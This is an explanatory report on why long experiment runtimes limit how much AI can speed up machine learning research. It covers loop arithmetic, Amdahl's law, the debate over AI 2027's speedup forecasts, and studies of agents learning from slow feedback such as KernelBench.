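# How slow experiments limit the speedup from AI in machine learning research

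## What is the feedback loop in machine learning research, and how long does it take?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. Its researchers learn mostly by experiment. They change something, such as the design of a model or the data it trains on, run the new version, compare the result with the old one and decide what to change next. Each such cycle is a feedback loop. AI systems now do a growing share of the work in the loop, especially the programming. They less directly affect how long an experiment takes to run, which can be less than a second or more than three months. How much AI can speed up AI research therefore depends partly on how much of each loop researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

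### Training runs and their results

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters in a series of steps. In each step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next piece of the text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is the whole series, from the first batch to the last. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order.

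A run's compute, the amount of arithmetic it requires, grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule c = 6pd, where c is the number of arithmetic operations, p the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. Doubling both the model size and the data therefore quadruples the compute. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of processor that does most machine learning arithmetic). A model with 410 million parameters took 2,730 GPU-hours in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which is nearly four months on one GPU or about a week on the study's 16.

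This is why large runs need many processors. The main training phase of the language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took roughly 235,000 GPU-hours, which would be almost 27 years on one GPU but took about 23 days on up to 512. Usually, each processor handles a share of every batch, and the processors pool their corrections before the next step. The amount of computation depends on the length of the training passages as well as the size of the model. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), the same 259-million-parameter model took 28 GPU-hours to train on passages of 512 tokens (word fragments) and 83 on passages of about 32,000.

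Researchers use "scale" loosely to mean model size and training compute together. Frontier scale is the scale of the strongest current models, which is far beyond that of the 4-million-parameter model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days.

Researchers most often measure a run's validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held out of training. Loss is convenient because researchers can measure it during the run, and because it often falls regularly enough with scale for them to fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. But loss can be unsuitable for comparing models trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs from different years with datasets from different years,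 so they could not use loss on one fixed dataset to rank the models. They instead scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), although this gave noisier results.

Noise lengthens the wait for a result reliable enough to act on. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve a language model by trial and error. The agents re-tested 23 of their best candidates, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The inflation averaged only 0.4 points, but improvements late in a project are also small.

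### The parts of one loop

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described choosing what to try as vital, but it took little dedicated time, while writing and debugging code took a lot. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Each round is itself a small feedback loop in which the researcher guesses the cause, tries a fix and tests it. Queueing and monitoring came up mainly among participants who worked on large runs. One of them painstakingly tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet and had to consult the documentation for the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs.

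These interviews predate agents that can carry out the whole cycle. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent sole charge of designing an image-recognition model, and they spell out its loop step by step:

1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments and proposes a single change, with a written reason.
2. It edits the code, checks that the new version fits the compute budget, and records the plan.
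3. It submits the job to a shared cluster and stops.
4. The job waits in the queue until machines are free, and then runs.
5. The agent wakes when the job has finished, reads the main metric and notes how it compares with the best version so far.
6. It keeps the change if the metric improved and reverts it otherwise, then starts again.

Hands-on time is the time a person or an agent spends working in the loop, which covers every step here except the fourth. Experiment latency is the time from launching the experiment to having a usable result, including time in the queue. Loop length is the sum of the two.

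In the *Athanor* experiment, waiting took far more time than hands-on work. Four agents, each with eight GPUs, worked for 104 hours on a model with 4 billion parameters. They were active for about 9% of their time and waited on jobs for 87% of it. A typical turn of agent work lasted 4 seconds, a full evaluation took 26 minutes, and a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. The agents ran several experiments at once, so the 87% is a share of their time, not of any single loop. Zhou and colleagues had also built their system to remove routine engineering, which lowers the hands-on share. A human researcher doing the same work by hand would spend far longer than 4 seconds between runs, and would wait for a smaller share of the loop.

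Latency also includes time not spent on computation. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used agents to improve a model that ranks search suggestions at Meta. The median run took 3.54 hours on 64 GPUs, including submission, scheduling, training, evaluation and the delay in retrieving the metrics. In total, 1,252 runs finished, but another 2,798 attempts failed or had to be restarted, overwhelmingly because of temporary infrastructure faults.

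Loop length can also change within a project. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), the median time was 2.5 hours to set up a model and get the first score, and 46 minutes for later rounds, which reused the setup. The slowest tenth of cases took at least 15 hours for the first score and 3.2 hours for a later round.

### Throughput and serial depth

Suppose an experiment takes a day on one machine and a laboratory has eight machines. The laboratory's throughput is then eight experiments a day. Buying eight more machines doubles the throughput, but each experiment still takes a day.

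Now suppose that each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, because the researcher needs to know whether a new design works before deciding how to refine it. If each experiment takes a day, the researcher can run only seven in a row in a week, no matter how many machines are available. Serial depth is the number of successive experiments that fit into a period when each is designed after seeing the result of the last.

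Meta's agents finished about 40 runs a day for 31 days. They launched the runs in 131 rounds, about one every 5.7 hours, with each round nominally testing seven candidate changes and including one run to gauge random variation. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran one experiment at a time, because its designers wanted to know exactly which change had caused which effect. It completed about 130 substantial runs in ten weeks, fewer than two a day. Meta's project produced nearly ten times as many results, but both projects went through about 130 successive rounds of choosing and testing, which took Meta less than half as long. How much the extra results in each round are worth depends on whether good ideas can be tested side by side or each one emerges from the one before.

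### Typical latencies

Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, collected feedback times for several kinds of task as part of an argument that slow feedback limits methods that learn from very many trials. They count only the time needed to check a proposed solution, a measure close to experiment latency. The frontier row below shows the training time for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, from a list of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

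| Experiment | Typical latency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of a game result, a formal proof or a problem with a known answer | under 1 second | Rozanov and colleagues |
| GPU kernel (a small program for one operation on a GPU): compile and time it | about 2 to 30 minutes | Rozanov and colleagues |
| Machine learning engineering task, such as a data-science competition problem | about 2 minutes to 1 hour | Rozanov and colleagues |
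| Training a 4-million-parameter language model | under 1 hour on one GPU | Lourie and colleagues |
| Reinforcement-learning job on a 4-billion-parameter model | 1.6 hours | Zhou and colleagues |
| Training a search-ranking model at Meta | 3.5 hours on 64 GPUs | Li and colleagues |
| Training a 259-million-parameter language model | about 14 to 42 hours on two GPUs | *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* |
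| Training a 410-million-parameter language model | about 7 days on 16 GPUs | *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* |
| Language-model research: testing a new training recipe | under 1 day to several months | Rozanov and colleagues |
| Frontier training run (Grok 3) | 90 days | Epoch AI |

A unit test, which checks that one small piece of code does what it should, usually finishes within seconds, so it belongs near the top of the table. The times for the 259- and 410-million-parameter models are GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs, so they leave out time lost to queues and failures. The range for language-model research comes from a study of training with academic resources, and a company with more processors could finish many of the same experiments sooner.

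Training time depends on hardware as much as on model size. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, used less than 1% of Grok 3's training compute, according to Epoch AI, but took 133 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. This capacity has not made frontier runs shorter, because developers have trained larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs will probably not exceed around nine months, because a developer planning a longer one would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms before starting.

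The frontier runs in the bottom row are not typical, because companies make few of them and many more smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, the generation of training data and other research. How long researchers wait therefore depends mostly on the times in the middle of the table, and on how often they need a run near the bottom to get a result they can trust.

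### Two readings of the claim about waiting

This report examines the claim that AI shortens a feedback loop less when waiting takes up a larger share of it. Suppose a researcher spends two hours preparing an experiment and reading its result, and AI cuts that to twelve minutes. If the experiment runs for ten minutes, the loop shrinks from 130 minutes to 22, but if it runs for 22 hours, the loop shrinks only from 24 hours to a little over 22.

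That is about calendar time, meaning how soon the next result arrives. It is easy to confuse with the researcher's working time, which AI reduces by 108 minutes in both cases. With the slow experiment, the researcher can use the saved time for a second project, or to prepare more experiments to run in parallel if there are machines available. A survey that asks researchers how much time AI saves them could therefore find a large effect in a laboratory whose results arrive hardly any sooner. One of Owen's interviewees made the related point that the overall effect of automation might be much larger or much smaller than an estimate of working hours suggests.

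Under either interpretation, the calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same. But an agent that makes the training code run faster also shortens the wait, and one that chooses better experiments needs fewer loops to reach the same result.

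## How much can AI speed up a loop that is mostly waiting?

If AI only does the hands-on work faster and leaves the experiments unchanged, we can calculate how much the loop speeds up and the limit on that speedup for even the most capable AI. The limit is low when runs take much longer than the work around them. People who expect AI to accelerate research a great deal mostly accept this arithmetic, but they think AI will change the experiments too.

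### The limit for one loop

Let H stand for hands-on time and L for experiment latency, so that one loop takes H + L. An AI that makes the hands-on work s times faster shrinks that part to H/s and leaves L as it was. The speedup is the old loop length divided by the new one:

speedup = (H + L) / (H/s + L)

As s grows, H/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of (H + L)/L, or 1 + H/L. A researcher who works for an hour and then waits for an hour can at most double the pace, even with an AI that works instantly.

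The table below assumes one hour of hands-on work. The first AI does it ten times faster, in six minutes, and the second a thousand times faster, in under four seconds.

| Experiment latency | Loop without AI | Loop with s = 10 | Speedup with s = 10 | Speedup with s = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 61 minutes | 7 minutes | 8.7 | 57.5 | 61 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour 6 minutes | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
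| 24 hours | 25 hours | 24 hours 6 minutes | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The better AI is far more useful than the first when runs take a minute, but when they take a day, it saves less than six minutes more than the first, out of more than 24 hours.

The formula is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once. The work that can't be split among processors limits how much faster the program can run. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives the general form, 1/(1 − τ + τ/s), where τ is the share of the task that becomes s times faster. Substituting H/(H + L) for τ gives the formula above.

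Each speedup of the hands-on work also leaves less to gain from the next. In the one-hour case, using AI to do the hands-on work ten times faster cuts it from half of the loop to an eleventh, after which even infinitely fast work would speed up the loop by only another 10%. The agents in the *Athanor* experiment spent most of their time waiting on jobs, so they were already near this point. It is then worth shortening the run itself. If a run takes 24 hours, making it 10% shorter saves 2 hours 24 minutes, more than twice what eliminating the hour of hands-on work would save.

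Some of the waiting is for people rather than machines. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review had become a new bottleneck. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, modelled the same eightfold rise and found that if other work cannot take the place of coding, even coding 23 times faster makes researchers only 2.75 times as productive. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to the share of a task that needs fresh human judgement. A more capable AI might take over the reviewing and some of the judging, but it can shorten the wait for a training run only by changing the run or how people use it.

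This is one reason an AI's score on research-engineering problems is a poor guide to its effect on the pace of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists real-world bottlenecks that such scores leave out, including the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change worked.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula applies when latency is fixed, the researcher runs one experiment at a time, and the project needs the same experiments as before, but AI can change all three of these conditions.

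Experiments finish sooner when the training code runs faster. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed the code up. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Large runs probably have much less. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. One view was that companies already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially in large experiments.

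An AI can also watch a run and stop it once the outcome is clear. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, says that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Suppose half of a project's 24-hour runs fail and a monitor can recognise each failure after six hours. The average run then takes 15 hours, and with six minutes of hands-on work the loop is about 1.7 times faster than the original 25 hours. The gain depends on reliable early signs, since a monitor that stops runs too early would also discard ideas that start slowly and finish well.

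Faults also lengthen the wait, as they did in Meta's search-ranking project. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, which Anthropic estimates would have taken a person two to three days. People waiting for those jobs got their results days sooner, although the jobs themselves ran no faster.

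An AI agent can save time by acting on results while researchers are away. A ten-hour run that starts at 5 p.m. ends at 3 a.m., and a researcher who reads the result at 9 a.m. has lost six hours. An agent can read it at 3 a.m. and launch the next run immediately.

The assumption that experiments run one at a time is the easiest to drop, since a researcher with spare machines can run several at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites John Gustafson's similar 1988 reply to Amdahl, in which he argued that people who get more computing capacity often take on more work in the same time, so the workload does not stay fixed.

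### The gain from needing fewer runs

The third assumption matters most when runs are long. A project of ten successive experiments, each with an hour of hands-on work and a 24-hour run, lasts 250 hours. An AI that does the hands-on work ten times faster cuts this to 241 hours, a speedup of 1.04.

Suppose the researcher learned nothing from five of the ten runs. Bugs spoiled two of them, and the other three tested ideas that the researcher could have ruled out by looking more closely at earlier results. If the AI also prevents those five runs, the project needs five loops of 24.1 hours, or 120.5 hours. The speedup is 2.07, and almost all of it comes from avoiding those runs, because halving the number of runs would double the pace even if the AI did the hands-on work no faster than a person.

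In general, an AI that divides the number of runs by k multiplies the speedup of a single loop by k:

speedup = k × (H + L) / (H/s + L)

Latency does not limit k, but the project needs at least one run to confirm the result, so k can be at most 10 in this example.

Careful checking is also more worthwhile when runs are long. If the AI spends an extra hour checking the code and the plan before every launch, each loop grows from 24.1 hours to 25.1, so the checking saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one failed run in 25. With one-minute runs, it would be quicker to launch the experiment and see what breaks than to spend an hour checking.

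The largest k achievable in practice is uncertain. In March 2024, before agents could carry out whole experiments, Forethought's interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine a company in which each employee had 30 AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run, and their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from about 2 to 20 times.

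The researchers disagreed about how much of the waste AI could remove. One expected a significant gain from avoiding bugs if "bug" included misunderstanding the question and running an experiment that could not answer it. Plain coding errors waste little time in large runs because researchers usually test the code at small scale first, so the gain is smaller where the waiting is longest. One researcher thought that many people already choose experiments well, that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments are only a limited guide to the next. Another thought a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so an AI might pick more of the valuable ones.

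Anthropic has since tested something close to this. It collected 129 moments from work sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude models only what had happened up to then. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended judged whose next step was better. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. An AI with this record could prevent some wasted runs, but a researcher who always followed its advice would also replace many good choices with worse ones. The sessions included diagnosing a crash as well as choosing experiments, so the percentages do not directly give a value of k.

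### The dispute over AI 2027

The largest forecasts of AI speedup depend on gains of this kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best programmer at 30 times the speed and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster. They put the speedup of algorithmic progress at only about 5, because the coder would not much shorten the runs, the discussion of results or the choice of what to do next. The 5 comes from multiplying their estimates for five other changes:

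| Change that a superhuman coder would bring | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute, by catching bugs, stopping runs early and using processors more fully | 1.2 to 2 |
| Making each experiment more informative | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical AI copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

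Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The paper rounds this down to 5 and calls it a guess. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. Fast coding makes these changes practical, but the gain comes from changing which experiments researchers run or how they run them.

The speedups are much larger in the later stages of the forecast. An AI that can do everything the best human researcher does, 30 times faster, makes algorithmic progress 25 times faster, and two further stages make it 250 and 2,000 times faster. At these rates, about a year is enough for progress that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate would take human researchers well over a century with no increase in training compute.

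They anticipate an objection based on Amdahl's law, that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research as a whole can never go more than 10 times faster. They answer that progress is the product of how fast researchers carry out experiments and how good the experiments are. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up the half of researchers' time that goes into carrying them out. Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at a factor of 2, but the AI could exceed that because each experiment would bring more progress (the factor k again).

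Newman replied in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that research has far more than two parts. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and a gain in one activity does not always make up for a delay in another. For example, better algorithms will not quickly improve a model's answers to subjective questions if nobody can judge those answers well. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them.

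In the discussion below his post, Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI helps greatly with 190 of them but hardly at all with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. The example casts serious doubt on speedups of 250 and 2,000 but allows for speedups of 5 and 25, though Newman added that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speedups as small as 2.

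Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered that the later stages leave no such activities by definition, because an AI counts as a superhuman researcher only if it can do the whole job. Even if it were only as good as a person at Newman's ten activities, it would do them 30 times faster, and the cap would rise from 100 to 3,000. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a narrower reading of the stages. He still doubted that speed and numbers help where quality matters most, since many fast AIs that choose experiments badly might achieve little. A broader definition also makes each stage harder to reach. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speedup factors were too high, but also that some of its human-only times were too long.

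This exchange settles more about human work than about waiting. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster still waits 24 hours for a 24-hour run. Greenblatt agreed that the real question was compute, and he argued that much better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of it more than 100 times as useful. He extrapolated from differences between people, guessing that the best employees of an AI company use compute perhaps ten times as well as the median employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues matched the best rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which they attribute 3.25 to the choice of experiments. These are opinions from a small group of Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends, and nobody has observed a researcher better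 than the best human.

Multiplying many favourable factors may also overstate the total speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended their method to the superhuman researcher, the factors multiplied to 417. They judged this too high and preferred two estimates based partly on surveys, which gave 26 and 24. Similarly, Forethought's five interviewees gave separate estimates for fewer bugs, better priorities and so on, which typically multiplied to 14. When asked directly about overall progress, they typically answered about 5. One possible reason is that the gains overlap. For example, if a check before launch has already caught a bug, stopping the run early can't save any more time on that bug.

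Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary AI company with one whose researchers are far slower and less able. It argues that if the second would make much slower progress, then a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times faster, should outpace the ordinary one by a similar factor. Greenblatt put that factor at 10 or more, with 20 as his best guess. But the slowdown and speedup are not similar for a single loop with fixed latency. If the loop consists of one hour of work and a 24-hour run, researchers 50 times slower would make it about three times longer, from 25 hours to 74, while researchers 50 times faster would save only 59 minutes. The argument therefore works only if the faster company finds a way of working that depends less on long runs.

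The speedups measured so far are much smaller. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets a November 2026 METR investigation as showing that AI has at least doubled the pace of capability progress at Anthropic. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this compute brings AI's share below half. His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, 2026), in which researchers working four times as fast raise the pace of AI R&D by a factor of only about 2.15 if compute stays the same. A doubling is well below Newman's cap of 100, so it cannot settle the disagreement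 about the much larger speedups in the later stages of AI 2027.

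## How does slow feedback limit what an AI agent can try and learn?

Slow experiments also give an AI agent fewer chances to find something that works and fewer results to learn from, an effect that the loop-length formula leaves out. AI systems often succeed by making a huge number of attempts and checking each one automatically. A program learning Go can play and score millions of practice games, but an agent that must train a language model to test each idea may get only a few dozen results in a month.

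### The Feedback Information Loop hypothesis

In June 2026, Rozanov and colleagues turned this observation into a hypothesis. They use the term "Feedback Information Loop" to mean only the time needed to check an answer. They propose that as this time grows, it sets a fundamental limit on purely data-driven methods, which rely on large amounts of data and computation instead of human knowledge about the problem.

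The hypothesis qualifies the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods of this kind eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Rozanov and colleagues reply that the best-known successes came where checking was very quick. With checks that each took less than a second, AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games of Go, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from about 5 million problems with checkable answers, and the theorem prover AlphaProof from about 80 million formal problems.

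They take a million checks as a low estimate of what such methods need, and a thousand as an idealistic figure for a much more efficient method. The table below gives their totals, rounded, for checks that run one after another:

| Time per check | A thousand checks | A million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
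| 1 day | 2.7 years | about 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | about 19,000 years |

An agent could avoid waiting for each check by using a second model trained to predict the result. Rozanov and colleagues argue that this model would itself have to learn from the results of many slow checks, and that its predictions could fail on real problems unlike those it had seen.

### Number of checks and the chance of success

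An agent can also run checks in parallel. If it runs k at a time for a period B, and each takes τ, the number of checks is

M = kB/τ

Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. All M attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^M, provided they are independent, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose an agent has 30 days, runs ten checks at a time, and succeeds with one attempt in a thousand (p = 0.001).

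| Latency | Checks in 30 days | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 432,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 300 | 26% |
| 1 week | about 43 | 4% |

Increasing the latency from a minute to an hour has almost no effect on the chance of success, because 7,200 checks are still more than enough. With day-long checks, the agent can expect only 0.3 successes in the month. Beyond that latency, the chance of success is roughly proportional to the number of checks, so doubling the latency nearly halves the chance.

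Better attempts can make up for fewer checks. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one success rises to 95% with day-long checks and 35% with week-long ones. Rozanov and colleagues want to raise each attempt's chance of success by building in human expertise. A more capable model may also make better attempts, and language models learn much of what they know from existing text, without running any experiments.

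### Training on slow tasks

These formulas describe search at the time of use, when the model's parameters stay fixed and a single success is enough. Reinforcement learning also needs scores that show which behaviour to strengthen. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails with the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. With p = 0.001 and eight attempts per group, this happens more than 99% of the time.

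Slow checks also make each group of attempts take longer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, worked with data-science competition tasks where one run of the code took 196 seconds on average. An attempt with 20 runs would take 65 minutes, and each task needs a group of attempts. They traced most of the delay to the size of the datasets, so they had AI agents create 848 miniature tasks with 50 to 200 examples each, compared with an average of about 4 million in the originals. This cut the average run to 14 seconds and an attempt with 20 runs to under five minutes.

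The trained models were then tested on 22 full-size competitions. The largest model reached a medal-winning score in six, up from three before training, while the two smaller models improved from three to five and from four to five. Practice on fast tasks therefore helped with slower ones, although the numbers are small and the slower runs still took minutes rather than days.

Latency can also bias what a model learns. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, studied training that updates the model's parameters as results arrive, without waiting for the slowest attempts. If machines spend equal time on solutions that take a minute to test and those that take an hour, they produce 60 times as many results for the quick ones. Slow solutions are also more likely to hit a time limit. On one text-classification task, the model settled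 on a simple method that ran in less than a second, even though slower methods scored higher.

Yang and colleagues corrected for this bias by weighting each result in proportion to how long its test took. The model then found slower methods that performed better, although its programs still tended to get faster during training. The weighting doesn't add results, so what the model learns about slow solutions still rests on few tests.

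The second change was to give partial credit. A program that loaded the data and trained a model but failed to save its answer scored higher than one that crashed at the start, so the model could also learn from failed attempts. With both changes, a 3-billion-parameter model trained separately on each of 12 competition tasks scored 22% higher on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 without this training.

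Developers of larger models also train without waiting for the slowest attempts. *GLM-5* (2026) and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) both describe such systems for agents whose tasks vary in length. This keeps the machines busy, but the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two side effects. Short attempts finish first and would dominate early training, so the developers generate several batches of attempts before the first update. The model may also change several times during one long attempt, so part of the attempt comes from an older version. The developers exclude the outdated parts, and reject the whole attempt if too little of it is recent. Outdated attempts are harder to handle when tasks are longer, because the model may go through many updates before a week-long experiment ends.

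### The KernelBench experiment

Rozanov and colleagues tested their proposal on KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced in *KernelBench* (2025). In each task, a language model receives code written with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and must write GPU kernels that produce the same output faster. Rozanov and colleagues used the 100 single-operation tasks, where each check takes minutes.

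Their baseline was iterative refinement, in which the model writes a kernel, sees the result of the check and tries again. Their own method, which they call inductive bias search, adds a programmer's usual order of debugging. It puts each kernel through five questions:

1. Does the code compile?
2. Does it run without an error?
3. Is the output correct?
4. Is it at least as fast as the PyTorch version?
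5. Is it at least twice as fast?

The system finds the first question answered "no" and tells the model to focus on that problem. For example, if the model's code does not compile, the system gives it the error message and tells it to fix the error before doing anything else. The rest of the setup was the same for both methods. The table shows the percentage of tasks that reached each stage, first with the baseline and then with staged search.

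| Model | Compiles | Correct | Correct and at least as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22 → 34 | 4 → 11 | 1 → 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 → 41 | 6 → 11 | 0 → 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 → 53 | 2 → 12 | 0 → 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28 → 57 | 9 → 20 | 5 → 9 |
| Devstral 2 | 38 → 69 | 9 → 14 | 5 → 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53 → 63 | 21 → 33 | 4 → 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 60 → 63 | 22 → 23 | 5 → 1 |
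| DeepSeek-Coder | 58 → 59 | 18 → 20 | 3 → 5 |

Staged search helped all six general-purpose models write more correct kernels, but the improvement in speed was statistically significant for only one model. Two smaller models gained little or nothing, and one of them wrote fewer correct kernels than before. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a separate test with 176 tasks, similarly found that prompting and repeated refinement are good at getting code to compile but poorly suited to making it correct and fast.

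The experiment shows that debugging advice can help a model write kernels, but it does not test whether slow feedback makes such advice more valuable. Rozanov and colleagues compared two methods on the same tasks without varying the latency, so staged search might have had the same advantage if each check had taken a millisecond. A direct test would give both methods 5, 50 and 500 checks on the same tasks and measure whether the advantage of staged search shrinks as checks become plentiful. Rozanov and colleagues call their results an initial validation of the hypothesis, but in their appendix they write more cautiously that the results are consistent with it, which describes the evidence better.

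The last two rows of the table come from a comparison with models that had extra training on code. Staged search hardly helped these models, which Rozanov and colleagues take as evidence that human guidance matters most when data is scarce. But the rows also suggest that extra training may be a way around slow feedback. With the baseline method, the coding version of Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote correct kernels for 22% of tasks, compared with 2% for the general version. Staged search raised the general version's rate only to 12%.

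The baseline was also a weak example of data-driven methods, because it did not train the models to write kernels. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had done so three months earlier, using reinforcement learning on 6,000 kernel-writing tasks and 128 GPUs to check the model's work. On the same 100 KernelBench tasks, the trained model wrote a correct kernel every time and beat ordinary PyTorch on 99. Even Claude Opus 4.5, without this training, beat PyTorch on 88. Rozanov and colleagues had cited a figure from February 2025 of under 20% for the best models. Dai and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they allowed up to 200 steps per task and counted the best kernel. But the scores show that checks of this kind are fast enough for large-scale training.

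CUDA Agent also relied on human knowledge. Its designers wrote a standard procedure for improving a kernel and rewarded the model for passing stages: producing a correct kernel, then one clearly faster than ordinary PyTorch, then one that also beat PyTorch's automatic compiler. When they rewarded the raw speedup instead, the share of kernels that beat the compiler fell from 97% to 60% across all 250 tasks. Staged goals therefore helped here too, but as part of training rather than a substitute for it. High scores on KernelBench may also overstate practical skill, since *FastKernels* (2026) reports that other agents developed around the benchmark did not reproduce their results in its production setting.

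### How many checks does an agent need?

The figure of a million checks is an assumption, and recent systems have needed far fewer. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs by having a language model modify earlier ones, used millions of attempts, and each check had to take at most 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that its successor, *AlphaEvolve*, needs only thousands of attempts, so it can use about 100 hours of computation on each. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) then beat AlphaEvolve's result on one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, with fewer than 150 checks.

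Human knowledge contributed to that last result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) points out that ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for this problem include the best known score and advice on where to place the circles. It finds that such hints strongly affect how many attempts a system needs. The number of checks needed therefore depends on the hints as well as the problem, which fits Rozanov and colleagues' advice to raise p when checks are scarce.

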